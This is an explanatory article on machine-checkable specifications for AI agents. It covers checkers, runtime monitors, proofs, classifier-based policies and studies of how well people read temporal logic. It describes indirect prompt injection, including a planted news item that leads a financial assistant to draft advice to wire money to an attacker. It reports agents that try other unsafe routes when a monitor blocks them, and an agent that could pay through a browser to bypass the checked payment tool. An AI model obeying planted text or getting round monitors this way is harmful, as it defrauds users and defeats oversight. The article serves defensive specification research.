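# Properties required of machine-checkable specifications for AI systems

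## What is a machine-checkable specification for an AI system?

A machine-checkable specification for an AI system states what the system must, may or must not do, in a form that lets a program decide whether a given piece of behaviour satisfies it. A program can check "Stay within the customer's budget" once somebody has fixed which number is the budget, which events count as spending, and over what period to add them up. Nobody has yet managed to make "Be considerate to the customer" checkable in this way. Engineers have long checked circuits and software against such specifications. Interest in applying them to AI has grown with agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots) chooses a series of actions such as querying a database, sending an email or charging a card. Some of those actions are hard to undo, and nobody can work out in advance from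 the model's code which ones it will choose.

Machine-learning researchers also use the word "specification" more broadly. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it means the whole task of conveying to a system what its designers want. The brief on specification gives the easy example of picking the tiles of an image puzzle that contain a traffic light. The instruction is easy to write and people will mostly agree on the answer, yet no short program can decide whether a tile contains a traffic light. An instruction can therefore be precise enough for a person without being checkable by a program.

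The specification, the system and the checker need to be kept separate. The system here is the agent, meaning the model together with the tools it can call. A trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and events. The checker is a separate program that takes the specification and a trace and returns yes or no. In the notation of *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, a plan π = (a₁, …, aₙ) is a finite sequence of actions, φ is a property, and π ⊨ φ means that the plan's trace satisfies the property. The checker should be outside the agent because an untrusted party should not check its own work. Amazon Web Services' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a careful designer treats an LLM as untrusted because it is unpredictable and can be manipulated by text it reads.

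### The clauses of a travel-booking specification

*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026), a position paper, proposes six properties that machine-checkable specifications for AI systems need. It gives an example specification of about twenty lines for an agent that books travel for a user. The notation is illustrative, and the paper reports no agent running under it, but the example contains most of the kinds of clause that matter.

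The specification begins with the agent's permissions. The agent may search for flights and hotels, read the user's calendar, book flights and hotels, and charge a payment if the user explicitly confirms. A checker using such a list refuses any action not on it, so this agent could not, for example, send messages from the user's email account.

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches. For example, the sum of the charges committed in a session must never exceed the user's budget for that session. If the budget is $1,000 and $850 is already committed, a $150 hotel night satisfies the invariant and a $200 one violates it.

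A third clause is an obligation. Whenever the agent calls a search tool, it must first strip the user's full name, email address and passport number from the query. The clause could be rewritten as a prohibition on search queries containing those items, and it would rule out the same queries. However, the obligation lets a checker delete the passport number and allow the search to proceed, while the prohibition alone only lets it block the search.

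The clause on large payments is a temporal rule, since it concerns order and time. If a charge exceeds a threshold for that user, the user must confirm within 60 seconds before the charge goes through. Spelled out over a trace, with ≺ for "happens before" and θ for the threshold:

for every charge c with amount(c) > θ, there are a request q and a confirmation k, both for c, such that q ≺ k ≺ c and time(k) − time(q) ≤ 60 seconds.

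The formula specifies when the 60 seconds start, which the English leaves open. They start at the request for confirmation, which is the natural reading, but a programmer could also have started them at the confirmation and required the charge to follow within a minute.

A second problem is that the permission to charge a payment requires explicit confirmation without mentioning an amount, while the temporal rule requires it only above the threshold. Kumar and Jha may have meant every charge to need confirmation and large ones to need prompt confirmation, or they may have meant the threshold to exempt small charges. A checker that enforces both rules will require confirmation for a $4 airport locker, and the text does not settle whether that is stricter than they intended.

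The example ends with a threat model, which lists the attacks that the clauses should withstand. The attack here is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a search result hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. Kumar and Jha require the spending limit and the confirmation rule to hold whatever the search results contain.

### Tests, runtime enforcement and proof

There are three main ways to check a system against a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), an article about specifications for AI-written code, ranks them by how many cases each one covers.

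Testing covers only a finite number of sessions. A team might send the travel agent 500 booking requests, some with planted instructions in the search results, and have a program total the charges in each session. A single overspend proves that the agent can break the clause. If there are none, and the requests are a random sample of real ones, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 0.6%. For a service with 100,000 sessions a month, that could still mean about 600 overspends a month. The bound also doesn't hold against attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random.

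Runtime enforcement places a checker between the agent and its tools to examine each action before it takes effect. For the spending limit, the checker adds the proposed charge to the running total and compares the result with the budget. Designers choose what happens when an action violates the specification. *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, offers four responses: stop the agent, ask the user, run an action fixed in advance, or report the violation to the model and have it propose something else. The main advantage over testing is that enforcement applies to the sessions that occur in use, including those that no tester thought of.

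The checker can only block what passes through it, so a travel agent that also had a web browser could pay on a hotel's site without calling the payment tool. Blocking also cannot make an agent do something. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that combines proof with enforcement, gives the example of a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor can refuse a bad write, but it cannot make the agent read the file. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by checking whether any compliant continuation of the trace would still exist after the proposed call. This prevents the agent from reaching a point where it can no longer comply, but does not guarantee that it will comply. The check also assumes that no other process changes the state of the tools in the meantime, which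 would be false if two agents shared one travel budget.

Blocking unsafe actions can also make agents less useful. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they tried other unsafe routes. They caution that this result comes from a single study and needs replication.

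A proof covers every case in a mathematical model. Nobody can yet prove much about what an LLM will do, so He and colleagues verify an agent's plan instead. The agent first writes the plan in a restricted programming language, as a graph of steps with explicit conditions on the branches. For each step s, a program verifier keeps a formula Σ(s) that describes everything that could be true on arrival there. For each tool call under a branch condition g, it checks that Σ(s) ∧ g implies the tool's precondition, the condition that the tool's inputs must meet. At the end of every path it checks the policy rules. In one example, an airline's policy allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the passenger has flown no part of the trip. If a plan looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking and then cancels, the verifier rejects it before any tool runs, because one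 path reaches the cancellation without the check on flown segments.

Such a proof needs a model of the environment as well as of the plan. To show that a travel plan stays within budget, the verifier must assume something about the payment tool, such as that it charges exactly the amount in the call. He et al. supply these assumptions as tool contracts, each with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition that describes the result. If a hotel adds a resort fee at the desk, the customer can exceed the budget even though the proof is valid. Without any assumptions about the tool, however, the verifier would have to allow for any charge and would reject every plan that spends money. He et al. acknowledge that the proof depends on the contracts, and their runtime monitor aborts the task if a tool's result contradicts its contract.

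Their experiments show what proof and enforcement each contribute. On airline customer-service tasks, with verifier-checked plans but no runtime monitor, 80% of tasks were free of violations for GPT-5.4-mini and 58% for Gemini 3 Flash. Violations were still possible because some plans had passed only part of the verification, and the model that carries out a plan may depart from it. With the monitor on, both figures rose to 100%, and all four models in the study reached 100% across all 207 tasks. Conformance here means satisfying the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so the 100% is less impressive than it sounds, and He and colleagues mention that they corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The plans also helped models complete tasks. With the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, against 56% under the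 best competing method.

### Predicates that need a classifier

A program can check these clauses only if it can evaluate their terms. It needs addition to check the travel agent's spending limit, and an event log and a clock to check the confirmation rule. The rule on personal data is harder. A program can easily match the passport number as a string, but a query for hotels "suitable for the deputy mayor of Leeds and her two sons" contains none of the listed items and still identifies the traveller quite well.

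Kumar and Jha open with a scenario composed from documented types of attack. A financial firm's assistant reads client records and a news feed and drafts emails for a manager to review. An attacker publishes a news item with a paragraph telling the assistant to recommend that the client wire money to a given account. The assistant drafts the email, the busy manager sends it, and the money is gone before the daily compliance review. They argue that the firm lacked a clause allowing material from the news feed to inform summaries but not to produce "action-recommending content" directed at the user. They call this "a two-line invariant" that compiles to a runtime check.

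The clause may well fit in two lines, but it is hard to evaluate because a checker must decide whether a sentence in the draft derives from the news feed and whether it recommends an action. He and colleagues can track derivation when a plan passes a value from one tool to another, as when a refund amount must come from a reservation record. When an LLM reads twelve documents and writes a paragraph, there is no comparable record of where each sentence came from. The cautious assumption that every sentence derives from everything the model read would put the whole email under the ban. Recommendations are also hard to identify. "Wire the funds today" is one, and "Several large holders have moved their deposits" might be, depending on who is reading, so a list of forbidden words can't capture the distinction.

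The firm could use a narrower clause that a simple program can check, for example that no draft may contain a bank account number absent from the client's file. That clause would have stopped this email, but it would miss the next one, which advises the client to call a phone number. To keep the broader clause, the firm needs a learned classifier, which is a model trained on examples to score how likely a text is to be a recommendation. The machine-checkable condition is then "score above 0.7". A program can easily check that, but it is not the condition the compliance team had in mind, and the check is only as reliable as the classifier.

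Amazon already sells this arrangement. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (17 June 2026), customers can use classifier results for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data in the policies that govern their agents' actions, and the gateway evaluates those policies outside the agent's code. A sample policy in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* forbids requests whose score for violent content exceeds 0.7. AWS warns that a threshold set too low blocks legitimate requests and one set too high may let threats through. It recommends running the policy for days or weeks without enforcing it, collecting the scores, and comparing them with human labels. Customers can then compute precision (the share of flagged requests that deserved it) and recall (the share of bad requests that the policy flagged) at each threshold, and pick the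 best compromise.

To illustrate the compromise with invented numbers, suppose the financial firm's assistant writes 10,000 drafts a month, ten of which contain planted advice, and the classifier catches 95% of those ten while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The compliance team then reviews about 110 drafts a month to find nine or ten real cases, and one attack gets through every two months on average. The spending limit has no such error rate if the tool reports its charges correctly.

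A classifier can also make the check inconsistent. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a consultancy engineer's write-up, Jinno (2026) describes sending the same violent sentence in Japanese through Amazon's gateway four times. The policy blocked it three times. Jinno guesses that the score varied around the threshold. Four trials are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they illustrate how a fixed rule can give different verdicts on identical input when one of its terms is a model's output.

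### Constitutions and model specs

Developers of language models also write long natural-language documents about how their models should behave, under names such as "constitution" and "model spec". These are specifications in the ordinary sense, and they influence behaviour mainly through training. For example, in Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model gives feedback based on written principles, and this replaces much of the human feedback.

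The literature is divided on whether such a document belongs with the specifications above. Dantas and colleagues class Constitutional AI under specification as well as enforcement, because the constitution exists separately from the training that enforces it. Kumar and Jha object that after training there is no specification separate from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to audit or put under version control. The first view is right about the document, since its owner can keep numbered versions of the text. The objection is stronger for the deployed system, because no program takes the constitution and a trace and returns a verdict. A developer can have a second LLM grade traces against the text, but that grader is again a classifier, with the same kinds of error.

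Kumar and Jha grant that people without technical training can write constitutions, and a constitution can easily include a broad requirement such as "be considerate to the customer". A travel company can combine both approaches by using a model trained to respect budgets and setting a spending limit at the payment tool in case the training fails.

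## Which properties have been proposed, and by whom?

Kumar and Jha propose six properties and take a model for each from an older engineering discipline. The properties are based on needs that a company will soon have if it relies on a specification like the travel agent's, and that a checker returning only yes or no can't meet. For example, someone has to be able to write the next clause, another department will have its own clauses, and after an incident an auditor will ask which clause was in force.

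### The six properties and their models

One of their examples is an agent that loads customer records into a data warehouse, a database used for analysis. When a customer moves, the agent must keep the old address with its dates and add a new row for the new address. One clause of the specification requires exactly one current row per customer, and others forbid overlaps and gaps in a customer's history.

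*Elicitability* means that people who understand the domain can express specifications themselves, without being specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. A data engineer should be able to write the clause about current rows without learning TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems behave over time. The model for this is SQL, which analysts use to query databases without knowing the relational algebra beneath it.

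*Composability* means that specifications written by independent teams combine "without contradiction or silent override". The combination needs a defined meaning, usually conjunction, which requires behaviour to satisfy both specifications. Where conjunction would be unsound, named rules settle the conflicts. A compiler should detect inconsistent combinations before the agent runs. The property is modelled on module systems and interface contracts, which let programmers combine code from different teams.

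*Conformity* means that specifications about the same concept mean the same thing in every system. The idea comes from Ralph Kimball's work on data warehouses, in which the sales and billing tables refer to one shared definition of a customer. Suppose the billing team counts people with lapsed contracts as customers and the sales team does not. The clause "never delete a customer" would then protect different rows in the two systems, and a compiler would find no contradiction. Kumar and Jha conclude that composable specifications become ambiguous without conformity.

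*Adversary-awareness* means that specification writers assume the agent or an outsider may try to violate the specification. They must state what this adversary can do, and the runtime must uphold the constraint against an adversary with those abilities. In the warehouse example, the adversary is the agent itself, which may attempt any write to the customer table. The property is modeled on security definitions in cryptography. Under IND-CCA, a standard definition of secure encryption, an attacker may have encrypted messages of their choice decrypted and must still be unable to tell which of two texts another encrypted message contains.

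*Traceability* means that every enforcement decision can be linked to the specification that authorised or forbade the action. When the runtime rejects a write, the log should record the specification version, the clause and the responsible authority. Data engineers keep similar records, called lineage, of where each figure in a report came from.

*Governability* means that specifications change under an explicit authority and process. A specification needs an owner, a procedure for reviewing changes, a way to retire old clauses and a policy on keeping records. The main model is schema migration, in which engineers change a database's structure through numbered, reviewed steps. In another of Kumar and Jha's examples, a clinical safety committee owns the specification for an agent that suggests drug doses, and both the medical director and the head of information security must approve a new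 version.

### The evidence for the set

In their position paper, Kumar and Jha claim to be the first to assemble the six properties as a target for AI specifications, though they don't claim that any single property is original. They say assembling them matters because the field lacks a shared discipline for this work. They argue mostly by analogy to databases and cryptography, which did benefit from these properties. That is a good reason to expect each property to help here too, but it is weaker support for the set as a whole, since it doesn't establish that six are enough or that no other property would matter more.

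They are also building a prototype, CARMA, for agents that load data warehouses. Its compiler is meant to turn one specification into a runtime monitor and, for the most safety-critical clauses, a TLA+ model. In their July 2026 paper, they listed the specification language, the audit log and the versioned repository as implemented but not independently validated. Enforcement against a stated adversary and detection of conflicts between specifications were still in progress, and shared definitions covered only one domain. They reported no measured results and expected to publish an open-source version with reproducible experiments within twelve months.

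The unfinished parts involve a second team or an opponent and are probably the hardest. Implementing a language doesn't establish elicitability either. To establish that, data engineers would have to write clauses in the language, and somebody would have to check whether the clauses mean what the engineers intended. Kumar and Jha chose warehouses because practitioners have worked out the rules over decades and mainly need to transcribe them. A success there would therefore be little evidence about the financial firm's ban on recommendations drawn from news items, which has no comparable body of rules.

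### Requirements, certification and autonomous systems

Software engineers had a similar list long before. Under IEEE 830, a standard for software requirements last revised in 1998, requirements should be correct, unambiguous, complete, consistent, ranked by importance or stability, verifiable, modifiable and traceable. Its successor, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, adds feasibility. Traceability in IEEE 830 means linking a requirement to its origin and to later design documents, whereas Kumar and Jha want to link a decision at runtime to a clause.

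In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues worked with experts from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railways to identify what a machine-learning system needs before it can be certified. Most of their eight properties, such as robustness and explainability, describe the system or its data. The closest to our subject is specifiability, the extent to which a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely. They also report three properties that the US Federal Aviation Administration has considered as a basis for certifying any product: the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour ("intent"), the implementation matches those functions, and any extra parts do no unacceptable harm.

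Delseny and colleagues call their eight properties necessary but not sufficient. They add that it is difficult to prove that any chosen set covers everything certification is meant to achieve. Kumar and Jha's paper doesn't address this difficulty, which also applies to their six properties.

A 2021 British workshop on autonomous systems produced a list of ten open challenges. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) call for specifications that are natural to domain experts, which is close to elicitability. They also want tools that compare two versions of a specification by meaning, because a small edit to the text can change which behaviour is allowed. They leave formal languages for later because they think researchers first need to understand what to specify.

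*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, separates verification from validation. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification and the system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. Kumar and Jha propose no property for validation, so a specification that a domain expert wrote, a compiler accepted and a committee approved can still fail to meet those needs.

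The groups differ partly because they judge different things. Requirements engineers judge a document, and certifiers judge a system. Kumar and Jha mostly judge the infrastructure around the document (the language, compiler, log and repository).

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The checks on the travel agent concern actions that a program can observe, such as a charge. People often care more about outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt, and a checker can judge an action by its outcome only if it has some account of what the action will cause. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore ask for three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies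 the specification relative to the world model. In the probabilistic case, with specification φ, world model M and accepted risk δ, the verifier must establish that

P(the system violates φ, given M) ≤ δ.

The world model M can be wrong, as can the tool contracts in He and colleagues' proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how M's errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that a system satisfies φ for n steps, and M is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then satisfy φ in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even with a flawless proof, if ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and about 37% for 10,000.

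*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks specifications by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked, from level 0, no specification, to level 7, one that encodes everything humans might want in every context. At level 2, an opaque AI system interprets a natural-language text, as when one LLM grades another against a constitution. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties, such as a spending limit. Level 4 combines logic with neural networks that recognise human concepts. Amazon's policies with classifier scores resemble this level.

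The higher levels are hard to reach because words like "harm" are hard to formalise. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need a very detailed world model, since the same advice can help one person and injure another. They could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. When a component is hard to define formally, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system, as one of them, Sanjit Seshia, had advocated earlier. For example, engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from everyone on the road, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

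The main objection is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is less convincing because, even if an AI had such a model, it might be spread across the AI's weights in a form no human can audit.

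They accept that a model of human behaviour may not be both readable and accurate, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. This keeps the model accurate but makes proofs harder to obtain. For example, if other drivers might do anything, every route could end in a collision, and the verifier would have to reject every route.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

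The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has supported work of this kind since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple led at first. Under its original thesis, the programme aimed to demonstrate that AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

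Dalrymple explained the change of course in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The programme was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for its tools, but he now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the same abilities and that he would probably select no team. ARIA cancelled the competition and extended the toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to areas including software and hardware verification.

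In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she published as programme director in May 2026, Nora Ammann reports that £18 million originally meant for machine learning went towards the tools. She adds that the programme turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Specifications might have become a condition for deploying powerful AI under the original plan, but the new plan provides open-source tools that people can choose to use. The programme ends in late 2027.

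Specifications matter more under the new plan. Ammann argues that once AI systems can produce proofs in bulk and a small program can check them, people still have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. She therefore wants tools that help stakeholders express what they want, including knowledge that is tacit or spread across several parties. Auditing tools should expose counterexamples and hidden assumptions. When two people edit a specification at once, the software should merge their versions by structure and identify the constraint that a conflict violates.

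Two of her aims concern institutions. The first is that proofs should be portable, so that a regulator who receives one from a vendor has good reason to believe it is about the system actually running. The second is stewardship, which means keeping the technology accountable and open to challenge after deployment. The thesis reports no results for any of these aims.

### What Kumar and Jha leave out

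The table compares the lists. The last six rows are properties that Kumar and Jha do not include.

| Property | Who asks for it, and in what form |
|---|---|
| Elicitability | Kumar and Jha; Abeywickrama and colleagues; Ammann, including tacit knowledge |
| Composability | Kumar and Jha; Ammann, as structured merging; IEEE 830, as consistency within one document |
| Conformity | Kumar and Jha; partly Ammann, who wants a common foundation for different modelling languages |
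| Adversary-awareness | Kumar and Jha; Dalrymple and colleagues, in the world model; Song and colleagues, as attacks on the specification itself |
| Traceability | Kumar and Jha, from decision to clause; IEEE 830, from requirement to origin; Ammann, for changes |
| Governability | Kumar and Jha; Abeywickrama and colleagues, as evolution and mapped responsibilities; Ammann, as stewardship |
| Match with intent | IEEE 830; Delseny and colleagues; Abeywickrama and colleagues; Song and colleagues; Ammann, as auditing |
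| Completeness | IEEE 830; Delseny and colleagues; Abeywickrama and colleagues; Dalrymple and colleagues, for the world model |
| Lack of ambiguity | IEEE 830; Abeywickrama and colleagues |
| Feasibility | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148; Abeywickrama and colleagues; Dalrymple and colleagues |
| Legitimacy | Dalrymple and colleagues; Song and colleagues; Ammann |
| Affordable checking | IEEE 830; Abeywickrama and colleagues; Ammann |

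Completeness is the most serious omission, because the financial firm's specification could have had all six properties and still lacked the clause about news items. Kumar and Jha concede that specifications will still contain errors, but argue that the firm could at least attribute the failure to a particular version and revise it. That would help against the next attack, but it would not recover the first client's money.

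A compiler can't report a clause that nobody thought of, but tools do expose some gaps. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a specification that requires a warehouse robot never to hit a wall. A program that tries to derive a controller from it will report that none exists, because nothing in the specification prevents the walls from moving and hitting the robot. The program detects this gap because the missing assumption makes the specification impossible to satisfy. The software reports no error in the financial firm's specification because the missing clause only makes it easier to satisfy.

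The robot example also shows why feasibility is separate from composability. A compiler can detect that two clauses contradict each other, but whether a system can satisfy them may depend on the environment. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that common definitions of fairness conflict, so no system can meet all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system can satisfy a specification completely. "Earn at least 3%" meets this condition, but "earn as much as possible" does not, because the system always has a reason to earn more.

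A specification can satisfy conformity and still be ambiguous, because two teams can share a vague definition. The British Highway Code's rule for overtaking is to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Two car makers could adopt the same definition of cutting in without specifying how much space a lorry needs in the rain.

Governability requires a specification to have an authority, but not necessarily the right one. For example, a bank's compliance team could follow every step of its review process without ever consulting a customer. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally settle the acceptable level of risk. Ammann wants methods from social choice and bargaining theory for combining the preferences of people who disagree. Song and colleagues consider disagreement unsolvable but point to voting as a procedure that people accept. These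 proposals are much less developed than version control, which may be why Kumar and Jha require only a named owner and a process.

Finally, checking takes time and money. Under IEEE 830, a requirement is verifiable only if a finite and cost-effective process can check it. In Kumar and Jha's design, every tool call passes through a permission check, a policy check and an invariant check, but they give no figures for the delay. The travel agent's spending limit takes little computation to check, but the warehouse clauses cover every customer, so a naive checker would scan the whole table after each write. That would be impractical with ten million customers, although a better checker could examine only the changed customer's rows. Ammann asks for this kind of incremental checking in ARIA's tools.

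## Can domain experts read and write formal specifications?

A compliance officer knows which payments should need approval, and a logician knows how to state the rule so that a program can check it. If only the logician can write specifications, the officer has to explain the rule in English, the logician has to guess what the English leaves out, and the officer can't check the guess. Kumar and Jha call this translation a bottleneck, and they ask for elicitability so that the officer can write the rule directly. (In statistics the word has an unrelated meaning: a quantity such as the mean is elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting it truthfully.)

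As evidence, they argue that SQL, regular expressions and declarative configuration succeeded where more elegant notations failed because practitioners could use them. They don't say which notations failed, and SQL at least had another advantage. An analyst who writes a faulty query often notices at once because the result is obviously wrong, such as a list of customers that is too long. A specification clause produces no output when it is written, so unless the author tests it on recorded behaviour, a fault can go unnoticed for months, until an agent does something the clause should have blocked. The author therefore has to understand the clause well enough to predict what it will allow, and researchers have tested whether people can do this.

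### Reading and writing temporal formulas

Most of the tests use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and time. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula is true or false of a trace. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people understand LTL. The research began after two of the team attended a talk by a roboticist, whose short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither he nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed.

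The researchers ran four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on a logic course at a US university wrote questions for one another, and software prioritized the questions that produced disagreement. The researchers turned the most revealing questions into a survey, which they gave to 57 students on the next year's course, then in a shorter version to 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, and finally to 11 more students who reasoned aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. The shares of wrong translations were as follows.

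| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Many of the reading errors concerned "until". Suppose the travel agent must not charge the card until the user confirms, and somebody writes the rule as

(¬charge) U confirm

The formula requires the user to confirm at some point and forbids the agent from charging before then. Many readers miss the first requirement and think the formula also allows the user never to confirm, as long as the agent never charges. Suppose the user asks for hotel prices and then closes the app, so the trace contains a search but no confirmation or charge. This trace violates the formula even though the agent obeyed the English rule. To express that rule, the author needed the weaker operator W, which also accepts traces where the confirmation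 never comes. Half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud and two of the researchers read U as if it were W.

That mistake makes a specification too strict. Another common one makes it too loose. Greenman and colleagues asked participants to write that a red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer, with charges in place of the light, was

F(charge ∧ X G ¬charge)

The writer means that the agent charges once and never again. However, "eventually" can refer to any state, not just the first one with a charge, so the formula requires only that some charge be the last. If the agent charges at steps 1 and 3 and never again, step 3 satisfies the formula, but the customer has paid twice. A correct version is (¬charge) U (charge ∧ X G ¬charge), which also forbids charges before the last one. Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers made this kind of error,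 and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a robotics paper.

The most common writing error was leaving out the "always" operator, G. Without G, a rule against passport numbers in search queries would cover only the first state of the trace, and the agent could send the number in its second query without breaking the rule.

The formulas were short, which made these participants' task easier than a real author's, but they had no software to show them what their formulas meant, which made it harder. The researchers' English also caused some errors. Eighteen of the 57 students' wrong formulas were correct for a reasonable reading of the question that the researchers had not intended. But a compliance officer's English would be no clearer, and a tool can't reliably catch a misunderstanding. As Greenman and colleagues point out, if a system and its formula are wrong in the same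 way, the checker finds no conflict.

Studies of Z, an older specification language, gave similar results. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) summarises work from the 1990s by Rick Vinter and colleagues, who found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on the shortcuts of everyday language, such as judging a case relevant to a rule because it contained the same words. Formulas about familiar things in the real world encouraged this, which is a problem for elicitability because those are the formulas a domain expert works with. In a later study, presented as a counterpoint, students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. They scored highest on recognising symbols, the least demanding of the three tasks.

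### Judging whether a specification is good enough

A stakeholder who signs off a specification needs to know both what each formula means and whether every behaviour the specification allows would be acceptable. Researchers often claim that formal specifications help people judge this because humans can interpret them. In a search of papers from 2012 to 2022, Siu and colleagues found 25 that made such claims about temporal logic. Three cited some social science in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

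They then ran their own test with 62 adults from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. The test used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time windows and measured quantities to LTL. An STL clause might require a robot to stay at least two metres from an obstacle for the first ten seconds. Each participant learned the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, where any opponents stayed still. For each specification, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies it wins the game, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it. They earned money for each correct answer.

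Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" could expect to score 50%, above the average.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were right significantly more often than wrong about valid specifications, but most of their answers about specifications that allowed a loss were wrong, and this second effect was large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. This bias is bad for safety because a reviewer's main job is to find the bad behaviour that a specification still permits.

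Each participant saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference, and neither did the length or nesting of the formula. Familiarity with formal methods helped, but its correlation with the score was only 0.28. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong.

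Someone could understand every clause of an STL specification and still overlook a losing plan, as a chess player can know the rules and miss a checkmate, so the experiment doesn't show that people can't read STL. It also had no comparison group that judged ordinary written policies, and people might do just as badly with those. 62 participants may be too few to detect a moderate effect of format or complexity, and there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications. But the participants were doing the same kind of task as a committee that approves an agent's specification, and they did it on a small grid with opponents that stood still. If they had trouble there, reading the formulas is a poor safeguard for an agent with a payment tool.

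### Restricted English, diagrams and training

One reply is that experts should never see the formulas. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) gives the template as scope, condition, component, "shall", timing, and response. A rule for the travel agent might be "In booking mode, when the user withdraws consent, the agent shall immediately satisfy no_charges". FRET automatically translates each requirement into temporal logic and draws a diagram of its meaning. The template also requires details that authors might otherwise forget. An engineer who has to choose the timing is less likely to leave it unclear when a 60-second limit begins, as happened in Kumar and Jha's English wording.

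Users speak well of FRET. According to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), an industrial partner working on an aircraft engine controller found the FRETISH requirements "much more clear" than the natural-language ones, and valued the tool because it forced people to think about what the original text meant. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), which draws on several case studies, also finds FRET suitable for eliciting and understanding requirements. However, a user quoted in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) said that FRET takes time to learn and that its conditions and modes are not intuitive to a novice. For example, "when the budget is exceeded" could refer to the moment when spending passes the limit or to the whole time it stays above the limit. That paper adds a "whenever" construct for the second meaning, which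 34 of its 334 requirements used.

These are opinions, which are weak evidence of understanding. Siu and colleagues' participants also preferred the English format, but it didn't make them more accurate. Familiar words can also cause errors. Some of Greenman and colleagues' students used a notation that replaces X with the word "after". Several wrote "Red after (not Red)", as if "after" joined two clauses, as it does in English. The software interpreted "after" as "in the next state", applied it only to the words that followed, and accepted a formula with a different meaning. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state" for the last round, and their data suggest that this helped.

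Restricted English is probably the best available notation for routine requirements, because it limits what authors can write and makes them state the timing. Someone still has to check that the meaning the notation assigns to a requirement is the one its author intended.

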